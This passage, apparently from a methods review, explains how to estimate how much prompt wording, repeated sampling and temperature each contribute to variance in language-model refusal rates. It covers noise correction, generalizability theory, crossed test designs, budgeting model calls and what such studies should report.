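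Yang and colleagues warn that their two tests differ in more than the baseline. The resampling test uses ten sampled answers per prompt, while the paraphrase test uses either the model's next-token probabilities or the majority of three answers. The paraphrase test is also more demanding, because the edit must have a larger average effect than the paraphrase, whereas the resampling test only requires the original and edited answers to be distinguishable. Yang and colleagues don't estimate how much each difference contributed to the 12 results. Sampling the original, edited and paraphrased prompts equally often and applying one measure to all three would remove most of this ambiguity.

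Statistical significance is also a poor measure of how much an edit changes the answers. On the question about managing at home, swapping the gender changed the two models' answers by almost the same amount (0.0201 and 0.0192 on the researchers' scale). The change was significant for the 70B model but not for the 8B model, because the 70B model's answers varied less between repeats. A tester who counted significant results would therefore wrongly conclude that the 70B model was more sensitive to this edit.

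### Subtracting the sampling noise

To estimate the size of a wording effect, a tester can start with each wording's observed refusal rate and calculate the variance of those rates. The result is too high on average, because the observed rates would differ somewhat even if every wording had the same refusal probability. With $R$ responses to each wording, the expected variance of the observed rates is

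$$\text{E}[s^2] = V_{\text{wording}} + \frac{V_{\text{decoding}}}{R}$$

In the earlier example, four wordings had refusal probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.45. Their variance was 0.038 when we treated them as the only wordings of interest. If they are instead a sample from a larger set, the sum of squared distances has to be divided by three instead of four, which gives 0.051. The average decoding variance is 0.136, so with five responses per wording, the observed variance averages

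$$0.051 + \frac{0.136}{5} = 0.078$$

That is about 50% too high. More responses per wording reduce the excess, but slowly:

| Responses per wording | Average observed variance | Wording share it implies |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.119 | 47% |
| 5 | 0.078 | 36% |
| 10 | 0.064 | 32% |
| 20 | 0.058 | 30% |
| 50 | 0.054 | 28% |
| True value | 0.051 | 27% |

Subtracting the expected noise works better than waiting for it to shrink. If $\hat p_w$ is the observed refusal rate of wording $w$, the estimates are

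$$\hat V_{\text{decoding}} = \frac{R}{R-1}\;\text{mean}_w\big[\hat p_w(1-\hat p_w)\big], \qquad \hat V_{\text{wording}} = s^2 - \frac{\hat V_{\text{decoding}}}{R}$$

The factor $R/(R-1)$ is there because a few responses vary less around their own average than around the true probability.

Suppose the four wordings get 5, 5, 4 and 2 refusals out of 5. The observed rates are 1, 1, 0.8 and 0.4, with a variance of 0.080. The average of $\hat p_w(1-\hat p_w)$ is 0.100, so the estimated decoding variance is 0.125. Subtracting a fifth of that, 0.025, from 0.080 leaves a wording variance of 0.055. The wording share is then 0.055 / (0.055 + 0.125), or 31%. Without the subtraction, it would have been 39%.

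With only one response per wording, no correction is possible. The formula for the decoding variance divides by zero, and no other formula would work, because we can learn only the average refusal probability from single verdicts on many wordings of a request. If that average is 0.775, every wording might have a refusal probability of 0.775, or the model might always refuse 77.5% of the wordings and never refuse the rest. The wording share is 0% in the first case and 100% in the second, but the verdicts would look the same.

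The corrected estimate can be negative. If four wordings all have a refusal probability of 0.8, the variance of their observed rates over five responses averages 0.032, and the amount subtracted also averages 0.032. The estimate therefore averages zero, which is the true value, but it often falls below zero. A tester who averages over many requests should keep the negative values, since replacing them with zero would bring back some of the upward bias.

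Averaging over requests is usually necessary, because four wordings give a poor estimate of the spread across a larger set. Even if the refusal probabilities followed a bell curve and the tester knew each one exactly, a variance estimated from four wordings would have a standard error of about 82% of the true variance. Averaging the estimates over 100 similar requests reduces this to about 8%.

Adding more requests doesn't fix an uncorrected estimate, because the excess is there for every request. Wang shows this with a mathematics test, using five answers per question to estimate how much the difference between two models varies across questions. Without the correction, the typical error was about 70% even with 2,000 questions, because the real differences between questions were much smaller than the noise in the answers. The effects of mild typos may well be similarly small relative to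 the noise. If the wording variance is 0.005 and the decoding variance is 0.15, the uncorrected estimate from five responses averages 0.035, seven times the true value.

Keeping the individual verdicts also makes the estimate of decoding variance more precise. Some testers rerun a whole benchmark and look only at how much the overall score moves. In an example by Wang with 100 coin-flip questions and five runs, that estimate had about 500 times the variance of one based on the spread within each question. With the same data, the typical error is about 71% of the true value using overall scores and 3% using the spread within each question.

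### What published splits have measured

Several studies have split the variability of model output in similar ways, but none of the ones below measured refusals.

| Study and outcome | Responses per prompt | Prompt share | Share from repeats | The rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Brittlebench*, correct answers, most open models | 1 | Roughly half | Part of the prompt share | Question difficulty |
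| *Brittlebench*, correct answers, commercial models | 1 | Over 25% | Part of the prompt share | Question difficulty |
| Haase and colleagues, originality of ideas | 100 | 36% | 11% | Model 41%, model with prompt 12% |
| Haase and colleagues, number of ideas | 100 | 4% | 34% | Model 51%, model with prompt 11% |

*Brittlebench* calculates its split on six multiple-choice tests. The prompt edits include typos, extra spaces, added quotation marks, personas and paraphrases. Each model answered every version of a question once, so the prompt share includes any sampling noise. The paper therefore calls that share an upper bound.

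How far the true share lies below the bound depends on the decoding setting. If we sampled one verdict for each wording in the four-wording example, we would attribute the whole variance of 0.174 to the prompt, although wording accounts for only 0.038 of it. The bound would be exact under deterministic decoding. The researchers assume they are close to that case, and they ran Claude Opus 4.5 at temperature 0. The assumption is more doubtful for GPT-5, which requires a temperature of at least 1 according to the study of automated grading discussed earlier. Some of GPT-5's prompt share is therefore probably sampling noise.

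*Brittlebench* also nests the edits within questions, so the calculation treats a typo in one question as unrelated to a typo in another. An edit that lowers accuracy on every question can therefore contribute as much to the prompt share as an edit that helps on some questions and hurts on others. The average scores help to distinguish these two kinds of edit. For Claude Opus 4.5, random extra spaces lowered the average score by 6.5 points, while none of the three kinds of paraphrase lowered it by more than 0.4.

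Edits accounted for over half of the variance on MMLU and GPQA, two tests of academic knowledge, while question difficulty accounted for most of it on the other four tests.

Haase and colleagues did repeat their prompts. They asked 12 models for creative uses of a plastic bottle, with ten versions of the prompt and 100 responses to each version. Every model received the same ten versions, so the researchers could separate a prompt's average effect from its effect on particular models (the "model with prompt" share in the table).

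The share of variance due to the choice of model is irrelevant to a tester who studies one model at a time. If we exclude it and combine both kinds of prompt effect, prompts account for about 82% of the remaining variance in originality but only 31% of that in the number of ideas. Both figures come from the same responses, so the prompt share can be large or small depending only on which outcome is measured.

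Most of the 36% comes from changes to what the prompt asks for, which don't count as wording variance here. The prompts that raised originality gave the model a creative persona, told it to think across different fields, or told it to avoid generic ideas. The minor variations, including a paraphrase and a version with typos, scored about the same as the original. The share from repeats can include the effects of changes on the provider's servers as well as sampling. The split for the number of ideas comes from a linear model, which Haase and colleagues acknowledge isn't ideal for counts.

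*Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (Kunievsky and Evans, 2026) comes closer to the design a refusal study would need. Kunievsky and Evans asked five open models for numerical estimates on topics such as travel and personal finance. Each of 24 questions came with 12 sets of details, such as different incomes, and ten paraphrases. They made the paraphrases by translating the prompts through several languages and back into English. They collected 25 responses to each prompt at a temperature of 1. Using a method that accounts for the limited number of samples, they split the variance into parts for what the user wants, how the user phrases it, and what remains between repeats.

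For the two smallest models, variance between repeats dominated, and the wording share was low. Lowering the temperature reduced the share from repeats, especially for the smaller models. A model with a low wording share may still be sensitive to wording, because high variance between repeats makes the wording share smaller. For example, a wording variance of 0.02 gives a 10% share if the variance between repeats is 0.18, but a 50% share if it is 0.02. Reports of a wording share should therefore include both variances.

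*SCORE* (Nalbandyan, Shahbazyan and Bakhturina, 2025) tested prompts and seeds separately. It gave models a knowledge test of about 12,000 questions with ten different prompts, and then with one prompt and five seeds at a temperature of 0.7. It measured how often two answers to the same question agreed.

| Model | Agreement across prompts | Agreement across seeds | Accuracy across prompts | Accuracy across seeds |
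|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47.9% | 54.4% | 33.3% to 48.6% | 44.1% to 46.2% |
| Qwen2 7B | 49.1% | 92.5% | 34.6% to 44.8% | 44.4% to 44.9% |

For Llama, a new seed changed individual answers almost as often as a new prompt did, but the overall score moved by only 2 points between seeds, compared with 15 between prompts. The score moved more between prompts because a change in wording shifts many answers in the same direction, so its effect doesn't average out over many questions as sampling noise does. For Qwen2, changing the prompt affected both individual answers and the overall score far more than changing the seed.

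Nalbandyan and colleagues' results don't give a wording share, because none of their experiments varied the prompt and the seed together. Some of the prompts also ask for step-by-step reasoning and others don't, so they differ in more than wording.

Wang splits the noise by question: "prediction noise" is the variation between answers to the same question, and "data noise" comes from the choice of questions tested. Wang finds that a beta distribution whose two parameters add up to 1 is a good description of how the chance of success varies across questions. By the formula used for Biroli's data, each kind of noise then makes up half of the variance of a single answer.

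When a tester compares two models on the same questions, much of the data noise cancels because similar models tend to do badly on the same questions. Prediction noise then usually becomes the larger part of what remains. Wang estimates that on a coding test with 164 questions, two models must differ by 11 points to be distinguishable if the analysis ignores that they answered the same questions. Comparing the models question by question lowers this to 8 points, and also averaging over repeated answers lowers it to between 2 and 4. A comparison of original and edited requests has the same structure, since each request serves as its own control.

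Biroli's experiments did involve harmful requests, but the wording shares calculated from them ranged from 2% to 35% and depended strongly on the judge. None of this work provides a general figure for refusals. The share depends on the task, the edits and the temperature, so a tester has to measure it for each case.

### Probabilities or log-odds

The share also depends on the scale. All the calculations above use refusal probabilities directly, so a rise from 50% to 60% counts the same as a rise from 89% to 99%. Many statistical models for yes-or-no outcomes use log-odds instead:

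$$\text{log-odds}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

On this scale, a refusal probability of 50% is 0, 90% is 2.2 and 99% is 4.6. Each step of a given size multiplies the odds by the same factor, so going from 90% to 99% is a much larger step than going from 50% to 60%.

A common model gives each wording its own log-odds, with variance $\sigma^2$ between wordings. It then treats every response as a hidden score, which is the log-odds plus a random draw from a standard logistic distribution, and the model refuses if the score is above zero. The variance of that random draw is always $\pi^2/3$, or about 3.29, so the wording share is

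$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+3.29}$$

Here are two invented requests with two equally common wordings each. In both, the second wording multiplies the odds of a refusal by ten.

| Refusal probabilities | Wording share, probabilities | Wording share, log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 90.9% | 20% | 29% |
| 99% and 99.9% | 0.4% | 29% |

The two requests have the same variance shares on the log-odds scale but very different shares on the probability scale. Near 0 or 100%, even a large change in the odds barely changes the probability, so the wording variance on the probability scale is tiny. The decoding variance $p(1-p)$ also shrinks there, but by less. On the log-odds scale, the decoding variance is 3.29 at every probability.

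If we treat the four wordings in the example as the complete set, the wording share is 22% on the probability scale and 29% in log-odds. Both figures are correct, but they measure different things, so a study that reports one can't be compared directly with a study that reports the other.

In an experiment by Yang and colleagues, whether an effect looks important depends on the scale used to measure it. They asked Qwen3-32B whether short biographies described a professor or a nurse. Changing the gender in the text to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, a highly significant shift. Yet gender swaps changed the model's answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrases did, because most answers were so confident that a shift of 0.5 did not change them. For a biography on which the model was evenly split, the same shift would lower the probability of "professor"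 from 50% to 38%.

The probability scale suits questions about what users will see, such as how often two people who phrase a request differently get different verdicts. Log-odds are more useful when failures to refuse are rare and users can retry. If a rewording lowers the refusal probability from 99.9% to 99%, almost every response is still a refusal, but someone who keeps trying will need about a tenth as many attempts on average to succeed.

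With more than two labels, such as "refuse", "partial" and "comply", the tester must assign numbers to the labels to calculate a variance. Kunievsky and Evans avoid this with a version of their split that uses entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the label is. The wording part is how much entropy falls on average when we learn which wording the model received, and the rest is the entropy that remains between repeats of the same wording. In the four-wording example, the entropy of the verdict is 0.769 bits if we don't know the wording and 0.618 bits on average if we do. The wording share is therefore 20%, close to the 22% from the variances.

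Log-odds are harder to estimate from a few responses. If a language model refuses a wording five times out of five, the observed log-odds are infinite, and the noise can't be subtracted as before. Yang and colleagues avoid the problem by using the language model's probabilities for its one-word answers, but a refusal can take many forms, and many commercial services don't reveal token probabilities. The usual solution is to fit the statistical model above to the refusal counts of all wordings and requests at once, so that the estimate for a wording with five refusals out of five also draws on data from the others. The result then depends on the assumed distribution of the log-odds, usually a bell curve, and the data may provide little evidence about that assumption when most wordings get only refusals. Publishing the number of refusals and responses for every wording lets others redo the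 calculation on either scale.

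## A crossed design for safety evaluation and how to spend model calls

Safety tests often cover hundreds of requests, and testers may apply the same edits to all of them. The error in the resulting refusal rate depends on the numbers of requests, wordings and repeated samples. If the total number of model calls is fixed, increasing one of these means reducing another. A crossed design runs every request in every wording and repeats each combination. A small pilot with this design can show which of the three numbers is worth increasing.

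### Generalizability theory

The method, generalizability theory, comes from educational testing, where an essay's score can depend on the grader and the exam question as well as on the student. It treats each of these as a separate source of variance. A generalizability study (G-study) uses pilot data to estimate how much variance each source contributes. A decision study (D-study) then uses those estimates to predict the error of untested designs, such as one with twice as many graders.

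Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, simulates scores for an example in which three language models grade 120 short texts, using four wordings of the grading instructions and five runs of each combination. Repeated runs of the same combination agree almost perfectly. But a single score has a generalizability coefficient of only 0.74, where 1 means that all the variance relevant to ranking the texts comes from real differences between them. Running one combination five times raises the coefficient to 0.78, while four calls spread over two models and two wordings raise it to 0.88.

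Kishore chose the variances in the simulation, so these figures illustrate the arithmetic and aren't evidence about real models. They do show how repeats can agree closely while the spread among them leaves out most of the error. Every repeat uses the same wording and grader, so any error from those choices is the same each time.

### Random and fixed factors

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* applies this theory to language models. Messing describes a score as a sum of effects:

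$$Y = \mu + \alpha_i + \rho_v + \tau_h + \lambda_m + \text{interactions} + \epsilon$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, and the next four terms are the effects of item $i$, wording $v$, temperature $h$ and model $m$. The last term, $\epsilon$, is the variation between repeated calls with identical inputs.

Messing treats items and wordings as random factors because the tester could have chosen others and wants a result that holds on average across the possible choices. Using more items and wordings reduces the error. Temperature and model are fixed factors because the tester wants to know about the specific ones chosen. Averaging results from temperatures 0 and 1 wouldn't give a better estimate of what happens at either.

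An interaction is an effect that depends on a combination of factors. If a typo makes a model more likely to refuse one request and less likely to refuse another, the typo's average effect may be zero even though the interaction between item and wording is large. Messing includes interactions between pairs of factors and leaves interactions among three or more in $\epsilon$.

Ignoring these factors makes error bars too narrow, and adding items makes the problem worse. Messing simulated a tester who uses one wording, one judge and one temperature and calculates a 95% confidence interval from the differences between items. With 20 items, the interval contained the true value 45% of the time. With 2,000 items, it did so 5% of the time, because the interval had narrowed around an average shifted by the choice of wording, judge and temperature. The size of this drop depends on the variances chosen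 for the simulation.

### The AILuminate analysis

Messing's safety example uses 141 items from AILuminate, a benchmark that covers 12 categories of hazard. Three judge models labeled every item safe or unsafe, eight times for each combination of five instruction wordings and three temperatures. The 50,760 calls cost about $12. About 94% of the labels were "safe".

Two versions of the paper give splits that seem to contradict each other. The April 2026 version attributes the largest share to disagreement between judges about particular items, while the other attributes it to the judges' overall strictness.

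| Source of variance | April version | Other version |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | under 1% | 43.8% |
| Item | 17.9% | 20.8% |
| Item by judge | 44.2% | 16.7% |
| Prompt by judge | at most 1.2% | 12.4% |
| Repeats | 28.5% | under 0.5% |

The most likely explanation is that the first column describes a single label and the second describes the benchmark's average. Averaging divides the item variance by 141 and the item-by-judge variance by $141 \times 3$. Dividing the April shares this way makes the item-by-judge share 0.82 times as large as the item share, close to the ratio of 0.80 in the second column. Averaging also divides the variance from repeats by all 16,920 labels at each temperature, so it almost disappears. It divides the variance from differences in judges' strictness only by three, so those differences can dominate the variance of the average.

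The D-study compares possible benchmark designs, the smallest of which has one judge, one wording and no repeats. Using three judges and three wordings would require nine times as many judgments and cut the standard error by 49%. The full design would require 120 times as many judgments as the smallest, but would cut the standard error by only another 3% in the April version, or 5% in the other. Most of the extra judgments come from the eight repeats, which had little variance left to remove.

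The shares also depend on the scale. In log-odds, the item-by-judge share of a single label rises from 44% to 87%, and the share from repeats falls from 28.5% to 1.8%.

### Which model the repeats describe

None of these shares measures how randomly the tested model refuses, because that model wrote each response only once. The AILuminate analysis used stored responses, each paired with its request, and in the eight repeats a judge read the same response eight times. The wordings were versions of the judge's instructions, and the temperatures were also the judge's.

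The item variance hides any change that another try or a typo would have made to the tested model's answer. The experiment varied neither samples nor wording for that model, so a tester who read the results as a guide to refusals might conclude, without evidence, that repeated samples and wording hardly matter. Messing notes that the framework covers one layer of the process at a time, either the tested model or the judge.

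Another of Messing's examples does cover the tested models, but it measures correct answers. Three models answered 200 multiple-choice questions from the MMLU test, with five wordings of the instructions, three temperatures and eight repeats. Repeats accounted for 19.8% of the variance, and wording accounted for 9.6%, including its interactions with questions and models. So, for a given model and question, about two thirds of the variation came from repeats and a third from wording, averaged over the three temperatures. These results don't show whether refusals would split the same way.

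### The same design for refusals

To study refusals, the tester has to generate new responses from the tested model. The tester sends every request in every wording and draws several responses to each combination, separately at each temperature. Storing the responses lets the tester rejudge some of them and subtract the judge's noise.

At one temperature, with $N$ requests, $V$ wordings and $R$ samples of each combination, Messing's formula for the variance of the average refusal rate reduces to

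$$\text{Var} = \frac{a}{N} + \frac{b}{V} + \frac{c}{NV} + \frac{d}{NVR}$$

The table defines the four terms and gives invented values that would fit a model with a refusal rate of about 80%.

| Term | What it measures | Value |
|---|---|---|
| $a$ | Differences between requests, averaged over wordings | 0.05 |
| $b$ | Differences between wordings, averaged over requests | 0.0004 |
| $c$ | Effects of a wording that are peculiar to one request | 0.03 |
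| $d$ | Average decoding variance, plus any remaining judge noise | 0.08 |

For a typical request, the wording variance is $b + c$, so the wording share is $0.0304/0.1104$, or 28%. Almost all of the wording variance comes from $c$. The shared part, $b$, has a standard deviation of only 2 percentage points, but adding requests or repeats can't reduce it.

The formula applies only if "wording 3" means the same thing for every request, such as all capitals or a particular template. Random typos don't meet this condition, because the third typo version of one request doesn't correspond to the third version of another. For typos, the tester can treat the difference between the original and typo versions as a fixed effect, and the individual typo versions as random within each request.

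All four estimates should be made separately at each temperature, because $d$ in particular depends on it. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), which tested 11 judge models on grading essays, running the judges at a temperature of 0.7 instead of 0 accounted for between 38% and 100% of the variance between repeats. Repeats are still necessary with greedy decoding, since identical reruns don't always get the same verdict.

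### How to spend 2,000 calls

Suppose a tester has 500 requests and can afford 2,000 responses. With four wordings and one response to each, the variance is

$$\frac{0.05}{500} + \frac{0.0004}{4} + \frac{0.03}{2000} + \frac{0.08}{2000} = 0.000255$$

The standard error is the square root of this, or 1.6 percentage points. If the tester instead sends one wording four times, the last term stays the same but the two wording terms become four times as large, so the standard error rises to 2.4 points.

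| Requests | Wordings of each | Samples of each wording | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 4 | 2.4 points |
| 500 | 2 | 2 | 1.9 points |
| 500 | 4 | 1 | 1.6 points |
| 2,000 | 1 | 1 | 2.2 points |
| 200 | 10 | 1 | 1.9 points |

With one sample of each wording, the last two terms of the formula depend only on the total number of calls. For a given total, the best plan makes the first two terms equal, $a/N = b/V$. Here that means 125 requests for every wording, which is the ratio of 500 to 4.

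Running every combination is useful in the pilot but not always in the main test. The tester could prepare 20 wordings and give each request four of them in rotation, so that each wording covers 100 requests. With the same 2,000 calls, the shared term falls to $b/20$ and the standard error to 1.3 points. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) used a similar shortcut to study refusals of harmless tasks. For each text, it drew ten random combinations of the 15 personas and nine prompt versions instead of running them all.

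These calculations assume that the tester wants the average refusal rate over many possible requests and wordings. Two narrower questions have different answers.

If the tester cares only about the original wording, variation between wordings doesn't count as error. Four samples of that wording then give a standard error of about 1.4 points for new requests of the same kind, but the tester can't extend that result to users who phrase their requests differently.

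If only these 500 requests matter, the term $a/N$ drops out, and the standard errors become 1.2 points with four wordings and 2.2 points with one. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as AI 800-3, makes the same distinction for capability tests. It separates accuracy on a particular set of questions from accuracy over the wider population that the questions represent. Estimates for the wider population have wider error bars, so a difference between two models can be statistically significant on the benchmark but not over that population.

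### Measuring a difference instead of a rate

A tester may care more about how much an edit changes the refusal rate than about the rate itself. Sending both versions of every request removes $a$, since each request is compared with itself. If the true effect of the edit has variance $t$ between requests, and both versions have decoding variance $d$, the variance of the average difference is

$$\frac{t}{N} + \frac{2d}{NR}$$

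With $t = 0.06$ and $d = 0.08$, 2,000 calls give a standard error of 1.7 points if the tester sends 500 requests twice in each version, and 1.5 points if the tester sends 1,000 requests once in each version. Repeats reduce only the second term, while more requests reduce both. Jordan reports the same pattern in refusal data from an experiment with 60 requests that compared compliance with and without an earlier, larger request. Precision depended more on the number of requests than on repeats because most of the variance in the effects came from real differences between requests.

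Comparing two models on the same wordings also removes some error. If a wording raises both refusal rates by 3 points, the difference between the models stays the same. But wordings can affect models differently, and those differences don't cancel. In Messing's MMLU data, the interaction between wording and model was three times as large as the average effect of wording, though both were small.

### Why the pilot needs repeats

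Repeating each prompt makes the average only slightly more precise, but a pilot without repeats can't separate the effect of wording from the effect of sampling.

The usual estimates for a balanced design show why. They compare mean squares, each of which measures how much the results vary along one factor. Let $M_{\text{req}}$ be the mean square for requests, $M_{\text{word}}$ for wordings, $M_{\text{int}}$ for their interaction and $M_{\text{rep}}$ for repeats. Then

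$$\hat d = M_{\text{rep}}, \qquad \hat c = \frac{M_{\text{int}} - M_{\text{rep}}}{R}, \qquad \hat b = \frac{M_{\text{word}} - M_{\text{int}}}{NR}, \qquad \hat a = \frac{M_{\text{req}} - M_{\text{int}}}{VR}$$

These formulas extend the corrected estimator from the previous section to many requests and need repeats for the same reason. With $R = 1$, $M_{\text{rep}}$ can't be computed, so the pilot can estimate only the sum $c + d$.

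Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, gives the same reason for running every combination three times in a study of judge models.

Two repeats are enough to separate $c$ from $d$, and more repeats aren't always better. Suppose the pilot has eight wordings and 3,200 calls. The estimate of $b$ comes from differences between the wordings' average refusal rates, and other sources add a variance of $(c + d/R)/N$ to those averages. The added variance is 0.00058 with 80 requests and five repeats, but 0.00035 with 200 requests and two repeats. The second figure is still nearly as large as $b$, and the standard error of the estimate is about 0.0004. A pilot of this size could therefore easily miss the shared effect.

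Choosing between repeats and new wordings doesn't require knowing $b$. For a fixed set of requests and a fixed number of calls, replacing repeats with new wordings never increases the error in the average over wordings. Even if $b$ were zero, four wordings would give a standard error of 1.2 points, compared with 1.4 for four samples of one wording.

Messing suggests a pilot of at least 30 items, with three wordings and five repeats, which takes at least 450 calls. In a test of this advice on ratings of political ideology, estimates from 30 of the 150 items ranked the sources of variance correctly by size. The predicted error variance of the full design was within 6% for one scoring method and about 25% too low for the other. The test reused data from the full run, so a separate pilot could do worse.

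For refusals, 30 requests are probably too few. At the average flip rate Larsen measured at temperature 1.0, only about six would get more than one label in five samples of a single wording. A tester could add requests known to be borderline, but would have to weight them down to their normal frequency to avoid overestimating $d$ for the benchmark as a whole.

The number of wordings also matters. In Kishore's simulated data, the estimated variance between four wordings was 0.053, with a 95% interval from 0.016 to 0.996. Kishore recommends using six to ten wordings.

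A mixed model, which estimates all the sources of variability together, gives the same results as the formulas above when the data are balanced and can also handle missing responses. Keller and colleagues recommend a version for yes-or-no outcomes and demonstrate it on 22 language models and three capability tests. It estimates the variance between and within questions. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the publication, describes two tasks on which models averaged about 83%. One task had more consistent results on each question but larger differences between questions. The analysis doesn't treat wording as a separate factor, so a refusal study would have to add it.

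### Studies that run part of the design

Searches in early December 2026 found no study of refusals that crosses requests, wordings, repeated samples and temperatures. Biroli's experiments come closest, but they used a single temperature and mostly left the request text unchanged.

Larsen varied seeds and temperatures but not wording. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues tested 16 models on nine prompt versions, using greedy decoding throughout, so sampling did not vary. Some of their prompts let the model explain its answer while others required a single label, so the versions differed in more than wording.

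*RefusalBench* (2026) includes repeated trials of each prompt about biological research and attributes 2.2% of the variance in outcomes to differences between prompts. The prompts ask for different things, so this figure doesn't isolate the effect of wording. It is also hard to interpret because the paper reports a between-prompt variance of 0.405 in log-odds, which would be 11% of the total by the usual formula.

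*How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) uses five paraphrases of each starting request and looks for those that a model refuses although it accepts a close neighbor. A set like this would suit a crossed design. After checking the paraphrases, a tester could sample responses to each one repeatedly at several temperatures. One of the paper's rewriting methods softens or hardens keywords, which could change how harmful a request seems.

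### Checking that edits preserve meaning

Wording variance covers only edits that leave the meaning of a request unchanged. Kishore recommends having two experts confirm that the wordings are equivalent before any data is collected. For refusals, they should check that each version asks for the same thing, in the same detail and for the same stated purpose. Adding "for a novel" to a request, for example, changes its stated purpose.

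The experts should judge the paraphrases without seeing the verdicts. Someone who knows that a paraphrase turned a refusal into compliance may look harder for a difference in meaning, and removing such paraphrases would make the estimate of wording variance too low.

Typos need a different check, because a reader who has seen the original request will usually understand the version with typos. Someone who hasn't seen the original should read the edited request and write down what the user is asking for. The model may still misunderstand a request that this reader understood, so misunderstandings need their own label, as in Maddula's study.

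Wordings can also be too similar. Messing had a language model write the five versions of each instruction and warns that they may differ less than versions written by different people would. Messing therefore treats the measured wording variance as a lower bound. Requests written independently by several people from the same short description would give a more realistic range, but would need more careful checking.

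### What to report

Many papers leave out even basic facts about repeats. Anand checked 628 papers and found that fewer than one in four stated whether the researchers had run their evaluation more than once. Another researcher would need the following information to interpret or reuse the results of a crossed refusal test:

- The source and number of the requests, and how the tester chose them, with results for each category.
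- The rule behind each wording, whether every request received the same rules, who checked the meaning, and how many versions they rejected.
- The full model name, the service, the dates, and the reasoning and decoding settings, including whether the service actually applied the requested temperature.
- The number of repeats, and evidence that they were separate responses. In Anand's study, the service that relayed the calls initially returned a stored copy for 99.8% of the supposed repeats, which would have made the judges look perfectly consistent. Response identifiers revealed the problem.
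- The judge's model, instructions and temperature, how often it changed its verdict on the same response, and how often it disagreed with people.
- The number of empty, unreadable and misunderstood responses, and of missing verdicts. Some of Anand's judge models returned nothing because the limit on their output was too short for their reasoning.
- Estimates of $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ at each temperature, with confidence intervals and the scale used. Negative estimates should stay in the table.
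- Whether the conclusion covers only these requests and wordings or a wider population.
- The number of refusals and responses for every combination of request, wording and temperature.
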